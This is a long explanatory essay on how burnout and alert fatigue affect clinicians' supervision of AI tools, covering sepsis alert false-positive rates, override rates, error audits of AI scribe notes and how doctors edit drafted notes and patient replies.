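A doctor who learns that an error in a note they signed led to a patient's severe reaction to penicillin may sleep badly, dread the next clinic and start to doubt their own competence. Burnout would then follow from the error. A survey that asks about burnout and errors on the same day can't show which came first.

This alone could produce the well-known doubling. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 doctors have made a serious error and that burnout has no effect on errors. Suppose also that 65% of those 100 are burnt out afterwards, compared with 45% of the rest.

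| | Made an error | Made none | Share who made an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt out | 65 | 405 | 13.8% |
| Not burnt out | 35 | 495 | 6.6% |

The burnt-out doctors appear to be twice as dangerous, though in this example their burnout never harmed anyone.

In 2006, West and colleagues reported on residents at the Mayo Clinic who had answered the same questions repeatedly. Residents who reported an error went on to have worse burnout, and those with worse burnout were more likely to report an error later. Burnout and errors therefore probably contribute to each other, although these errors were again self-reported. Something else, such as understaffing, may also cause both, since an understaffed ward wears people out and gives them less time to check. If that is the main reason for the link, treating burnout without improving staffing would not make patients much safer.

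### Two opposed predictions

Suppose burnout does affect how clinicians supervise a tool. There are two plausible stories about how, and they point in opposite directions.

In the first case, exhausted doctors accept output unread because they have little energy to check it and the draft is already written. They catch a smaller share of the errors, while the share of correct output they accept stays high or rises.

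A second possibility is that detachment leads clinicians to distrust the tool and ignore it. A doctor who has become cynical about the hospital may see new software as just another management purchase. Ignoring the tool lets fewer of its errors through, but also wastes its correct output. The definition of burnout describes detachment from patients, so this explanation has to assume that the detachment extends to software.

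Clinicians may accept one tool's output and reject another's for the same reason, which is to save effort. Signing a drafted note takes one click, and so does dismissing a prescribing alert. A clinician who always does whatever takes least effort will seem to trust the first tool and distrust the second, without having any opinion of either. To tell distrust from saved effort, researchers would need a case where rejecting the tool's output takes more work than accepting it, such as discarding a drafted note and typing a new one. If burnt-out doctors do that more often than their colleagues, exhaustion would be a poor explanation.

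The largest piece of evidence here is a survey of attitudes to AI among 3,666 radiology residents across China, from the winter of 2020 to 2021. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) analysed it in *Radiology Residents’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 73% of residents agreed that AI helps to optimise diagnoses and reduce errors, and 78% agreed that radiologists should embrace it. They then estimated how burnout symptoms and long hours were associated with these views, after adjusting for age, training and other factors.

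| | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Burnout symptoms, and finding AI useful | 0.77 |
| Burnout symptoms, and agreeing that radiologists should embrace AI | 0.71 |
| Burnout symptoms, and expecting AI to reduce demand for radiologists | 1.89 |
| Working over 48 hours a week, and agreeing that radiologists should embrace AI | 1.28 |

Starting from 73%, an odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to about 67%, a smaller difference than the ratio might suggest, so even among residents with burnout symptoms a clear majority probably thought AI useful. In the last row, long hours went with more willingness to use AI and burnout with less, which is a good reason to treat workload and burnout separately. People with too much work may want any help they can get, while people who are burnt out may have stopped expecting help.

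These answers fit the second explanation, but they are only opinions. A resident can reject the statement "Radiologists should embrace AI" and still accept every mark on the screen at the end of a long day. The sonar staff trusted their software less but used it the same, which shows that trust and use can differ. Only 30% of eligible residents gave usable answers, and the survey can't establish whether the burnout or the opinions came first. Fear of losing one's job to software could contribute to burnout just as easily as result from it.

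Distrust can stop clinicians from using a tool, whether or not they are burnt out. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had worked with detection software. The endoscopists said that false alarms took mental effort and reduced their trust, and some had switched the software off. Most of those late in their careers had stopped using it, while those early in their careers tended to respond to every mark the software made. The researchers attributed this difference to expertise and did not ask about burnout. Any study of burnout and distrust would have to account for experience, because otherwise researchers could wrongly attribute senior doctors' scepticism to burnout.

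### The study nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to have measured both burnout and success at catching a tool's errors in the same people. Claims that burnt-out clinicians approve AI output without checking it, or that they reject it, are therefore extrapolations from studies of other things.

The missing study wouldn't be especially difficult to run. Researchers could ask doctors to review a set of drafted notes, some with planted errors and most without, and give everyone the same amount of time. The software would log whether each doctor opened the chart. The doctors would fill in a burnout questionnaire on a different day, so that a bad session didn't affect their answers, along with a measure of depression, because of what Fahrenkopf and colleagues found. They would also report how long they had slept and been awake. Testing each doctor once rested and once after a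 night shift would separate the effects of fatigue from those of burnout, provided half of them did the night session first. Including some cases without a draft would show whether burnt-out doctors supervise the tool less well or are less accurate in general.

The number of doctors such a study needs depends on the size of the effect it is trying to detect. Suppose each doctor sees 20 planted errors, the average catch rate is about 70%, and doctors' true catch rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting a 10-point difference between burnt-out and other doctors, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about 100 doctors in two equal groups. Detecting a 5-point difference would take just over 400, which probably means several hospitals.

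Even then, the study could show only that burnout and missed errors go together. To find out whether one causes the other, hospitals could introduce relief, such as protected time off or extra staff, to departments in random order and run the test before and after each department receives it. Extra staff would reduce workload as well as burnout, so the test would have to give everyone the same number of notes and the same amount of time.

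## Frequent alerts and the habit of dismissing them

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a tool when it is right. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 nursing editorial, describes a ward nurse who receives the night's third sepsis alert for patients she considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. This is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts because they get so many or so few are useful. Dismissing an alert and carrying on is called an override, and the override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss.

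### Why most alerts about a rare condition are false

Suppose software monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 2% have sepsis. It flags 80% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and gives no alert for 90% of those without it (its specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No sepsis | 98 | 882 | 980 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts (14%) are correct. Most are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff spend nine and a half hours finding 16 patients, or about 36 minutes for each one. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend catching a life-threatening illness, but the nurse checking the alerts sees about six false ones for every correct one.

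Real tools produce similar figures. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a model from Epic, a company that makes electronic health records. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays. When the researchers counted each patient once, 14.5% of the model's warnings were correct. But the model rescores patients throughout their stay, and when the researchers counted every prediction separately, only 4% of the warnings were correct.

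The rarer the condition, the more false alerts there are for each correct one. If only 0.34% of the patients had sepsis, the same software would raise about 38 alerts for each correct one. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes models with an area under the curve above 0.92, which is very good. At thresholds that caught most cases, they still triggered 45 to 68 evaluations for each child who went on to develop sepsis.

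### Override rates and mistaken dismissals

Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they get. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a 2006 review that found override rates of 49% to 96% for drug alerts. In the clinics that Ancker's team studied, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts from Epic's model in 2023.

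These rates don't measure how many dismissals were mistakes, because a correct warning can still be irrelevant to the patient. Experts have to review each case to find the share of overrides that were appropriate, and Ancker and colleagues could not do that for more than a million alerts.

A high share of appropriate overrides isn't very reassuring. In the sepsis example, a nurse who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 86% of the time but miss all 16 patients with sepsis. A better measure is the share of correct alerts that staff act on.

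Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are correct, a habit psychologists call probability matching. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent test in which 12% of the Epic model's alerts were correct, close to the 13% that staff acknowledged. The similarity may be a coincidence. Probability matching works badly unless staff can tell which alerts are correct. A nurse who answered a random 14% of the alerts in the example would reach only about two of the 16 patients.

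### Too much work or too many useless alerts

One explanation for alert fatigue is that clinicians have too much work overall and no attention left for alerts. Another is that so many alerts are useless that clinicians stop reading them. If the first is right, hospitals need more staff or fewer patients per clinician, but if the second is right, they need better alerts.

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using records from a network of clinics in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records covered 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can prescribe) over about 431,000 consultations. The software raised 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and nearly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care such as vaccines and cancer screening.

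The researchers measured the amount of work by counting patients and consultations per year. They couldn't judge each alert's usefulness, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Typically, about a quarter of a clinician's reminders and a third of their drug alerts were repeats. After adjusting for other differences between clinicians, they found the following for reminders:

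| Difference between clinicians | Likelihood of accepting a reminder |
|---|---|
| 100 more consultations a year | 1% higher (not significant) |
| One more reminder per consultation | 30% lower |
| Share of repeats 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower |

Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as their colleagues, but those who got more reminders per consultation accepted a smaller share of them. If the extra reminders caused this drop, adding more could reduce the total number accepted. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per consultation and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.60 per consultation. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and the clinician would accept only 0.56.

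The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, partly because acceptance was already too low to fall much further. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, but they accepted only 0.9% of them.

The researchers also tested whether a new reminder loses its effect as clinicians get used to it. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, which was for flu vaccination in people over 65. Many of these patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. An earlier study did find such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial.

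The finding on workload is weaker than it looks, because a yearly total is a poor measure of how busy any one day is. A part-time doctor with a packed clinic every Tuesday counts as having a light workload. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions, and they compared clinicians with each other rather than comparing each clinician's quiet and busy days. The study therefore doesn't rule out that doctors dismiss more alerts when they are running late.

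The link with repeats could also arise because clinicians who ignore reminders get more repeats, if the software repeats a reminder until somebody acts on it.

Other research gives some support to the idea that useless alerts lead clinicians to dismiss useful ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which experts reviewed overridden warnings about the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts arriving at the same time. But the 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

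An alert can also arrive at the wrong moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, a clinician described opening a chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status. Staff tended to dismiss such prompts quickly. Some participants reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so low fatigue can mean that staff have given up on a tool.

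### A sepsis alert in children's emergency departments

Alerts can make work more demanding even when they improve care. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, list a study by Kandaswamy and colleagues (2025) of an AI sepsis tool in a US children's emergency department. According to their table, the average NASA-TLX workload score among 40 clinicians and nurses rose from 43 to 57 with the tool. Gong and colleagues treat 10 points as the smallest difference that matters. Staff rated their trust in the tool at 3.8 out of 5, so the higher scores don't simply reflect dislike of it.

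*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports on what appears to be the same tool at two emergency departments. When a child's score crossed a threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and clinicians called a "sepsis huddle", a quick team discussion of the patient. After the tool was introduced, 1,114 of 331,061 visits, or about one in 300, involved sepsis. The tool predicted sepsis less accurately than its vendor had reported.

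Children with sepsis nevertheless received their first intravenous fluids 16.7 minutes sooner than before. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline significant drop. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7% of sepsis cases, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gong and colleagues interpret the higher workload score as a sign of alert fatigue and the effort of checking the tool's output. That is plausible, but they note that none of the 21 studies in their review used a validated instrument to measure the effort of checking. The higher score might partly reflect staff taking the alerts seriously, since calling a huddle is more work than dismissing a warning. Other changes in the department could also have contributed, because the comparison was before and after.

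The workload figure is best treated as preliminary. The US government grant for Kandaswamy's project was meant to prepare for a larger trial. The grant record, NIH RePORTER's *Human Factors and Implementation Evaluation of Pediatric AI Sepsis Model*, describes the aim as showing that researchers can measure trust, situational awareness and workload in a working emergency department.

### How nurses respond

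Nurses receive many of these alerts because they open patients' charts often and spend more time at the bedside. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a system at two emergency departments that sent sepsis alerts to nurses and let them decide whether to tell a doctor. The researchers reasoned that a doctor with 15 to 20 patients might not open the right chart in time to see the alert.

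Nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics promptly. The nurses may have been filtering well, but they may also have passed on alerts for the most obviously ill patients, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway. To judge the filtering, researchers would need to know how many of the other 45% of alerts were for patients with sepsis.

Nurses may find sepsis alerts more useful than doctors do. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, cites a study in which 180 nurses and 107 doctors and other prescribers assessed 362 sepsis alerts. Among the nurses, 30% said an alert had changed what they did for the patient, compared with 9% of the prescribers. A nurse may check vital signs again or call for help after an alert, while a doctor who already suspects sepsis has less to change in the patient's care.

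Wearable monitors, which track vital signs continuously, can produce far more alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerting. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled a patient was getting worse. Some hospitals switched alarms off because they were wearing nurses out.

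It is unclear whether a nurse with eight patients answers fewer correct alerts than a nurse with four. Understaffing plausibly makes the problem worse, since each nurse gets more alerts and has less time to check each one. Hospitals could test this by matching alert logs to staffing rosters and comparing the same nurses on well-staffed and short-staffed shifts. They would have to account for how ill the patients were, because sicker patients trigger more alerts and take more of a nurse's time.

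### What fewer alerts achieve and risk

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that nobody needs. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The rate could have fallen even if the pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining alerts. If they had accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would accept 70 of 500, which is an override rate of 86%. The change would still have spared them 500 pointless interruptions.

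Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeated alerts, and their data suggest that this is safer for some types than for others. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert also overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, so suppressing those repeats would have changed almost nothing. For reminders, they overrode 87.9% of repeats and accepted about one in eight, perhaps because they had more time at the next visit. Suppressing repeated drug alerts carries a different risk, because a warning that was irrelevant in March may matter in June if the patient's kidney function has worsened.

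Hospitals can also raise the threshold for an alert. In the sepsis example, suppose a higher threshold raises specificity from 90% to 97% but lowers sensitivity from 80% to 60%. The number of alerts falls from 114 to about 41, and 29% of them are correct. However, the number of patients with sepsis who get no alert rises from four to eight. If staff acted on half of the correct alerts before the change, they reached eight patients. To reach eight after it, they would have to act on two thirds of the correct alerts.

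With fewer alerts, clinicians could also become too confident that no alert means no problem. *Deciding with the machine* gives the example of an inexperienced nurse who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". In the Macquarie prescribing experiment, students missed dangerous medicines more often when the software failed to warn them than when they knew it was off.

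Tiering is a compromise in which only the most serious alerts interrupt the clinician and the others appear less prominently. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, concludes that tiering and software that learns which alerts to hold back have proved feasible only in single-site studies.

Staff do respond to some alerts. Stephen, Lucey and colleagues introduced a sepsis alert at a children's hospital after testing the process in simulations. The alert fired 264 times for 173 patients, and staff completed 89% of the bedside huddles. The low volume probably helped, but the preparation and the hospital's monitoring of whether huddles took place may have helped too.

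Clinicians' trust in alerts may matter as well as the number they receive. AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that clinicians came to trust the alerts from a tool called TREWS, and so addressed them much more often than clinicians in earlier studies addressed alerts from other tools. Nurses and intensive care doctors helped develop TREWS at Johns Hopkins University.

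Cutting alerts could do harm if the alerts save lives. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. With TREWS, a sepsis alert system, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. Neither figure proves that the alerts prevented deaths. In the TREWS comparison, for example, staff who answered an alert quickly may also have had more time for the rest of the patient's care.

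A randomised trial had less encouraging results. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports on an alert that four children's emergency departments in Colorado introduced in stages. The investigators said in an interview for CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* that they designed the alert to minimise alert fatigue. Clinicians saw it as an unobtrusive safety net, but the alert didn't change outcomes overall. The hospitals had already been working to improve sepsis care for ten years, so it may have had little to add.

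Some hospitals use software that calls the rapid response team automatically, without waiting for a clinician on the ward to decide. The team is a group of specialists who attend patients whose condition is getting worse. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study in which this change was associated with more calls to the team and fewer deaths in hospital. Ward nurses can no longer dismiss these alerts by reflex, but the response team has to answer the false ones and could tire of them too.

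## Catching rare errors in drafted notes and replies

A sepsis alert shows the nurse which patient to look at, but a drafted note is mostly right and has nothing to mark where it is wrong. A doctor with twenty drafts to sign after clinic is searching a few thousand words of fluent text for a handful of errors, much like Bainbridge's operators waiting for a rare fault.

### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

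A doctor checking a drafted note usually has to rely on memory of the conversation, whereas a radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the scan. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated the accuracy of their own drafts, typically 3.9 hours after the visit and, for a quarter of the drafts, more than 21 hours after. By then a doctor may have seen a dozen other patients. The draft may also fill gaps in the doctor's memory. Someone who can't recall whether the patient mentioned chest pain, and then reads "denies chest pain", could easily take the sentence as a reminder.

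Omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements because there is nothing on the page to question. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider health care, points out that finding an omission means recognising what is absent. A note that leaves out a patient's weight loss reads just as well as a note about someone who lost no weight. To catch the omission, the doctor needs an independent view of what belongs in the note.

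Errors can be hard to catch even when memory isn't a problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, report tests in which AI models looked for errors with the full transcript available. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing. Doctors don't read as language models do, but the result suggests that omissions are hard to find even with the full transcript.

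Some invented details are hard to notice because they make a note look careful. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the patient said the pain "started yesterday", and the draft dated it to mid-morning on August 9, 2026. Fox and colleagues expect readers to overlook details like this, but did not test whether they do.

O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers could catch a smaller share of the errors in AI scribe drafts, because a scribe's language model can build a sensible sentence around a mistake, whereas plain speech recognition often produces a wrong word that looks out of place. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI scribes, calls clinician oversight "a fragile safeguard", partly because omissions and shifts of emphasis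 are not always apparent from the text.

### How often drafts contain errors

Published error rates for scribes run from about one note in twenty to nearly every note, largely because researchers count different things.

In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians used a software scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and invented statements in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the software had misattributed something said in the visit or included it by mistake. The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

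Taylor's main result is that 94.7% of the drafts had no significant error, meaning none that a physician rated 4 or 5. The other 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan or a false statement that the patient has diabetes. At that rate, a doctor with 20 drafts a day would get about one with such an error daily.

The physicians rated their own drafts, so a draft with an omission they didn't notice counted as clean. They were also volunteers whom the project had asked to look for safety problems, so they may have read more carefully than they normally would.

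Fox and colleagues used AI reviewers instead. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two AI reviewers then compared each one with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if the note was reasonably defensible, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes). Several findings often described the same mistake, so the number of distinct errors was probably closer to 265.

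They then tested how much the result depended on the standard, using 115 of the notes.

| Source | What counted as an error | Who judged | Share of notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Potential for serious harm (4 or 5) | The patient's own physician | 5.3% |
| Taylor | Any harm rating above 0 | The patient's own physician | 32% |
| Fox and colleagues | Anything the reviewers could not defend | Two AI models and a tiebreaker | 27.8% |
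| Fox and colleagues | Anything the reviewer could not defend | The more lenient of the two models, alone | 54.8% |
| Fox and colleagues | Anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor | The stricter model, with a lenient instruction | 96.5% |

The scribes were the same in the last three rows, so the range from 28% to 97% comes entirely from the reviewers and their instructions. Two clinicians also checked samples of the findings; one upheld 20 of 21 and the other all 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine (nine in one sample and four in the other), so clinicians may apply a standard closer to the lenient one, although 13 cases are too few to be sure.

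The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines, the same part of the note as the penicillin line. One draft halved a patient's paracetamol dose. Another, from a consultation about chest pain, recorded an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That entry could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two products also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

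The audit is a limited guide to ordinary clinics. The scribes had no patient records, so they sometimes invented a name or sex that a hospital system would have supplied. Without those errors and the invented dates, the share of notes with a failure falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The consultations also involved no real patients, and the failure rate ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on the source of the recordings and scripts.

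The standard also affects which errors look most common. Omissions made up 23% of Fox and colleagues' findings, compared with 76% and 86% of errors in two earlier audits they cite. Their strict reviewers rejected most of the proposed omissions, because whether a fact belongs in a note is a matter of judgment and easy to dispute. The share of notes with at least one omission was 15.4%, close to Taylor's 18%.

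Rates per sentence look much smaller than rates per note. O´Kane and colleagues cite figures of 1.47% of note sentences with invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences with something left out. If inventions fell at random, the share of 30-sentence notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

In practice errors cluster, so they would affect fewer notes than if they were spread evenly. Even so, a vendor that quotes a 1.5% error rate and an auditor who finds errors in a third of notes could be describing the same product.

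### Comparison with human note-takers

Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, so an error rate for drafts alone doesn't show whether a scribe makes the record worse. In University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), researchers from the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten aspects of quality without knowing which ones AI had written. Human notes scored higher in all five cases, and the scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

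The human note-takers worked from a recording, presumably without patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than those doctors write at the end of a clinic. The drafts were also unedited, whereas in practice a doctor would correct them. Quality ratings are also a rough measure. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency notes in which pairs of scores on a version of the same scale had a correlation of only 0.07, though averaging over many raters reduces that problem.

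Other comparisons are less one-sided. O'Kane and colleagues found that reviewers often preferred AI notes, and that AI tended to omit less than clinicians but invent more. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own evaluation, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written ones. Human notes are evidently an imperfect benchmark, but doctors are least used to looking for invented content, since few would write down an examination they never did.

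### What clinicians change

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 AI-drafted note sections with the versions that 241 clinicians signed at the University of California, Irvine. Counts of everyday and technical health terms were both more than a quarter lower in the signed versions. Clinicians were mostly shortening the drafts. Replacing an everyday term with a technical one, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", accounted for about 1% of the everyday terms they removed.

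Cho and colleagues then sorted the 207 clinicians with enough notes into three groups by how much they edited:

| Group | Clinicians | Average net change in technical terms per section | Sections left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 (84.5%) | 19 fewer | 5.5% |
| Heavy editors | 28 (13.5%) | 142 fewer | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 (1.9%) | None | 100% |

The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, so the boundaries are partly arbitrary. The differences between people are still large, and specialty did not significantly explain them. The method counts terms, so it can miss edits that matter for safety, such as a doctor correcting a dose from 50 to 500 milligrams.

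In a smaller study, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) read 713 edited passages from 200 Irvine notes. Of the edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses, with some edits in several categories. One clinician changed a twice-daily dose of "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg". Edits to wording or tone were much rarer.

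Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the signed notes were correct, so their count of edits does not measure how many errors were corrected. Deleting a true but irrelevant test result counts as an edit about tests, and so does adding a detail that nobody said aloud.

Clinicians also adjust how certain a note sounds, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text in a draft, they added such qualifiers more often than they removed them. An overconfident diagnosis is a subtle error because every fact in the sentence may be right, but some clinicians evidently notice it.

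In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 clinicians why they edit these notes. Clinicians described drafts that gave the patient a spouse's transplant history, turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one, or left out symptoms the patient had denied. But only 17 of the 30 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, while 25 mentioned billing and legal requirements and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. The counts don't show how often each reason applies, but a good deal of editing clearly has little to do with errors.

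Editing habits also differ between workplaces. The Irvine clinicians mostly cut text, while those in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* mostly added it, with a median of 50 words added and none deleted per note.

### What few edits can mean

Physicians in the Davis pilot changed relatively little of what the software scribe wrote. The scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes, separately from the 356 that physicians rated. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words.

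If serious errors were as common in those 143 notes as in the rated drafts, about eight of the notes went into the record with a serious error. The true number could be much lower, because doctors are probably more likely to leave a good draft alone. It could also be higher if some doctors left drafts alone because they hadn't read them.

Edit records can't separate these possibilities, for a simple reason. The number of errors that a doctor corrects is

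corrections = drafts × error rate × catch rate

Suppose one doctor gets 100 drafts with errors in 5 of them and catches every one. Another gets 100 drafts with errors in 20 and catches a quarter. Both make five corrections, but the second doctor misses 15 errors. The missed-error formula uses the error rate and the catch rate separately, but an edit log gives only their product, mixed in with style changes.

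Research on other drafted documents shows that how much physicians edit is only loosely related to how much they check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the content of AI-drafted reports but reported no clear time savings because they still had to verify everything. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited the notes from simulated consultations, mainly to shorten them, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans.

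An unedited draft may also have gone unused. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, a study of a European health system, excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits from its analysis of editing time. Some clinicians had probably used those notes unchanged, while others may have ignored them or edited them after copying them into the patient's record. The researchers could not reliably tell these cases apart.

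Taylor suggests monitoring the share of notes that physicians leave unedited, to detect when they become less vigilant. A change in one doctor's share is more informative than a single figure, because doctors differ in how much they usually edit. But the share may also rise because the vendor has improved the software and the drafts need fewer edits. To tell whether the drafts have improved or the doctor has stopped reading them, a hospital could have someone compare a sample of the unedited notes with the recordings.

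### Busy days, late hours and months of use

If strain weakens checking, we would expect clinicians to edit drafts differently when they are busy or tired, but there is little evidence on this. One relevant paper, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, timed documentation for 68 visits at an orthopaedic office.

| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the AI's note | 66.1 seconds | 44.8 seconds |
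| Producing a note without AI | 85.1 seconds | 77.6 seconds |

Editing took 32% less time in the afternoon, while producing a note without AI took only 9% less. The published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 7 seconds for the 21-second fall in editing time, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance if the visits were independent.

The figures are consistent with people checking less carefully later in the day, but they also fit several harmless explanations. Afternoon visits may have been simpler, the drafts may have been shorter, or the physicians may have got faster as they went along. Nobody measured how many errors remained in the notes, so the faster edits could have been just as good.

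The large edit records don't show whether a clinician's editing changes with workload or experience. Cho and colleagues compared clinicians and specialties, but did not compare the same clinician's busy and quiet days. Guo and colleagues did not measure changes over time in their 200 notes, and they note that clinicians may edit differently as they gain experience with a scribe. Neither study shows whether a doctor reads the four-hundredth draft less closely than the fourth, as research on automation complacency would predict.

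Hospitals that keep both drafts and signed notes already have much of the data they need to study whether busy doctors miss more errors. They could match each edit to the day's appointment list and check whether the same doctor changes less after 25 patients than after 15. They would still have to compare some notes with recordings of the visits, because a hurried doctor might sensibly stop fixing style but keep correcting doses.

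### Drafted replies to patients

A drafted reply is easier to check than a drafted note in one respect, because the doctor can see the patient's message on the screen instead of having to remember it, but the reply can still leave out the most important thing.

In an early test, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, used GPT-4 to invent 100 questions from cancer patients and draft replies to them. Six radiation oncologists judged 58.3% of the drafts acceptable to send without editing. They thought 7.1% could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could pose a risk of death, most often because the draft did not tell the patient to seek urgent care. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how safe drafts are.

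Another result from that study may be less dated. The oncologists first answered the same questions without help. When they later edited the AI drafts, their replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the replies doctors had written unaided. They may have kept the extra material because it was useful, since much of it was patient education. The result is also consistent with a draft replacing the doctor's own view of what to say.

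In real inboxes, clinicians have not used most AI-drafted replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, in which clinicians typically used 12% to 36% of the drafts. In one study, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. An unused draft can't mislead the patient, but it still takes time to read. In a randomised trial in the review, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies.

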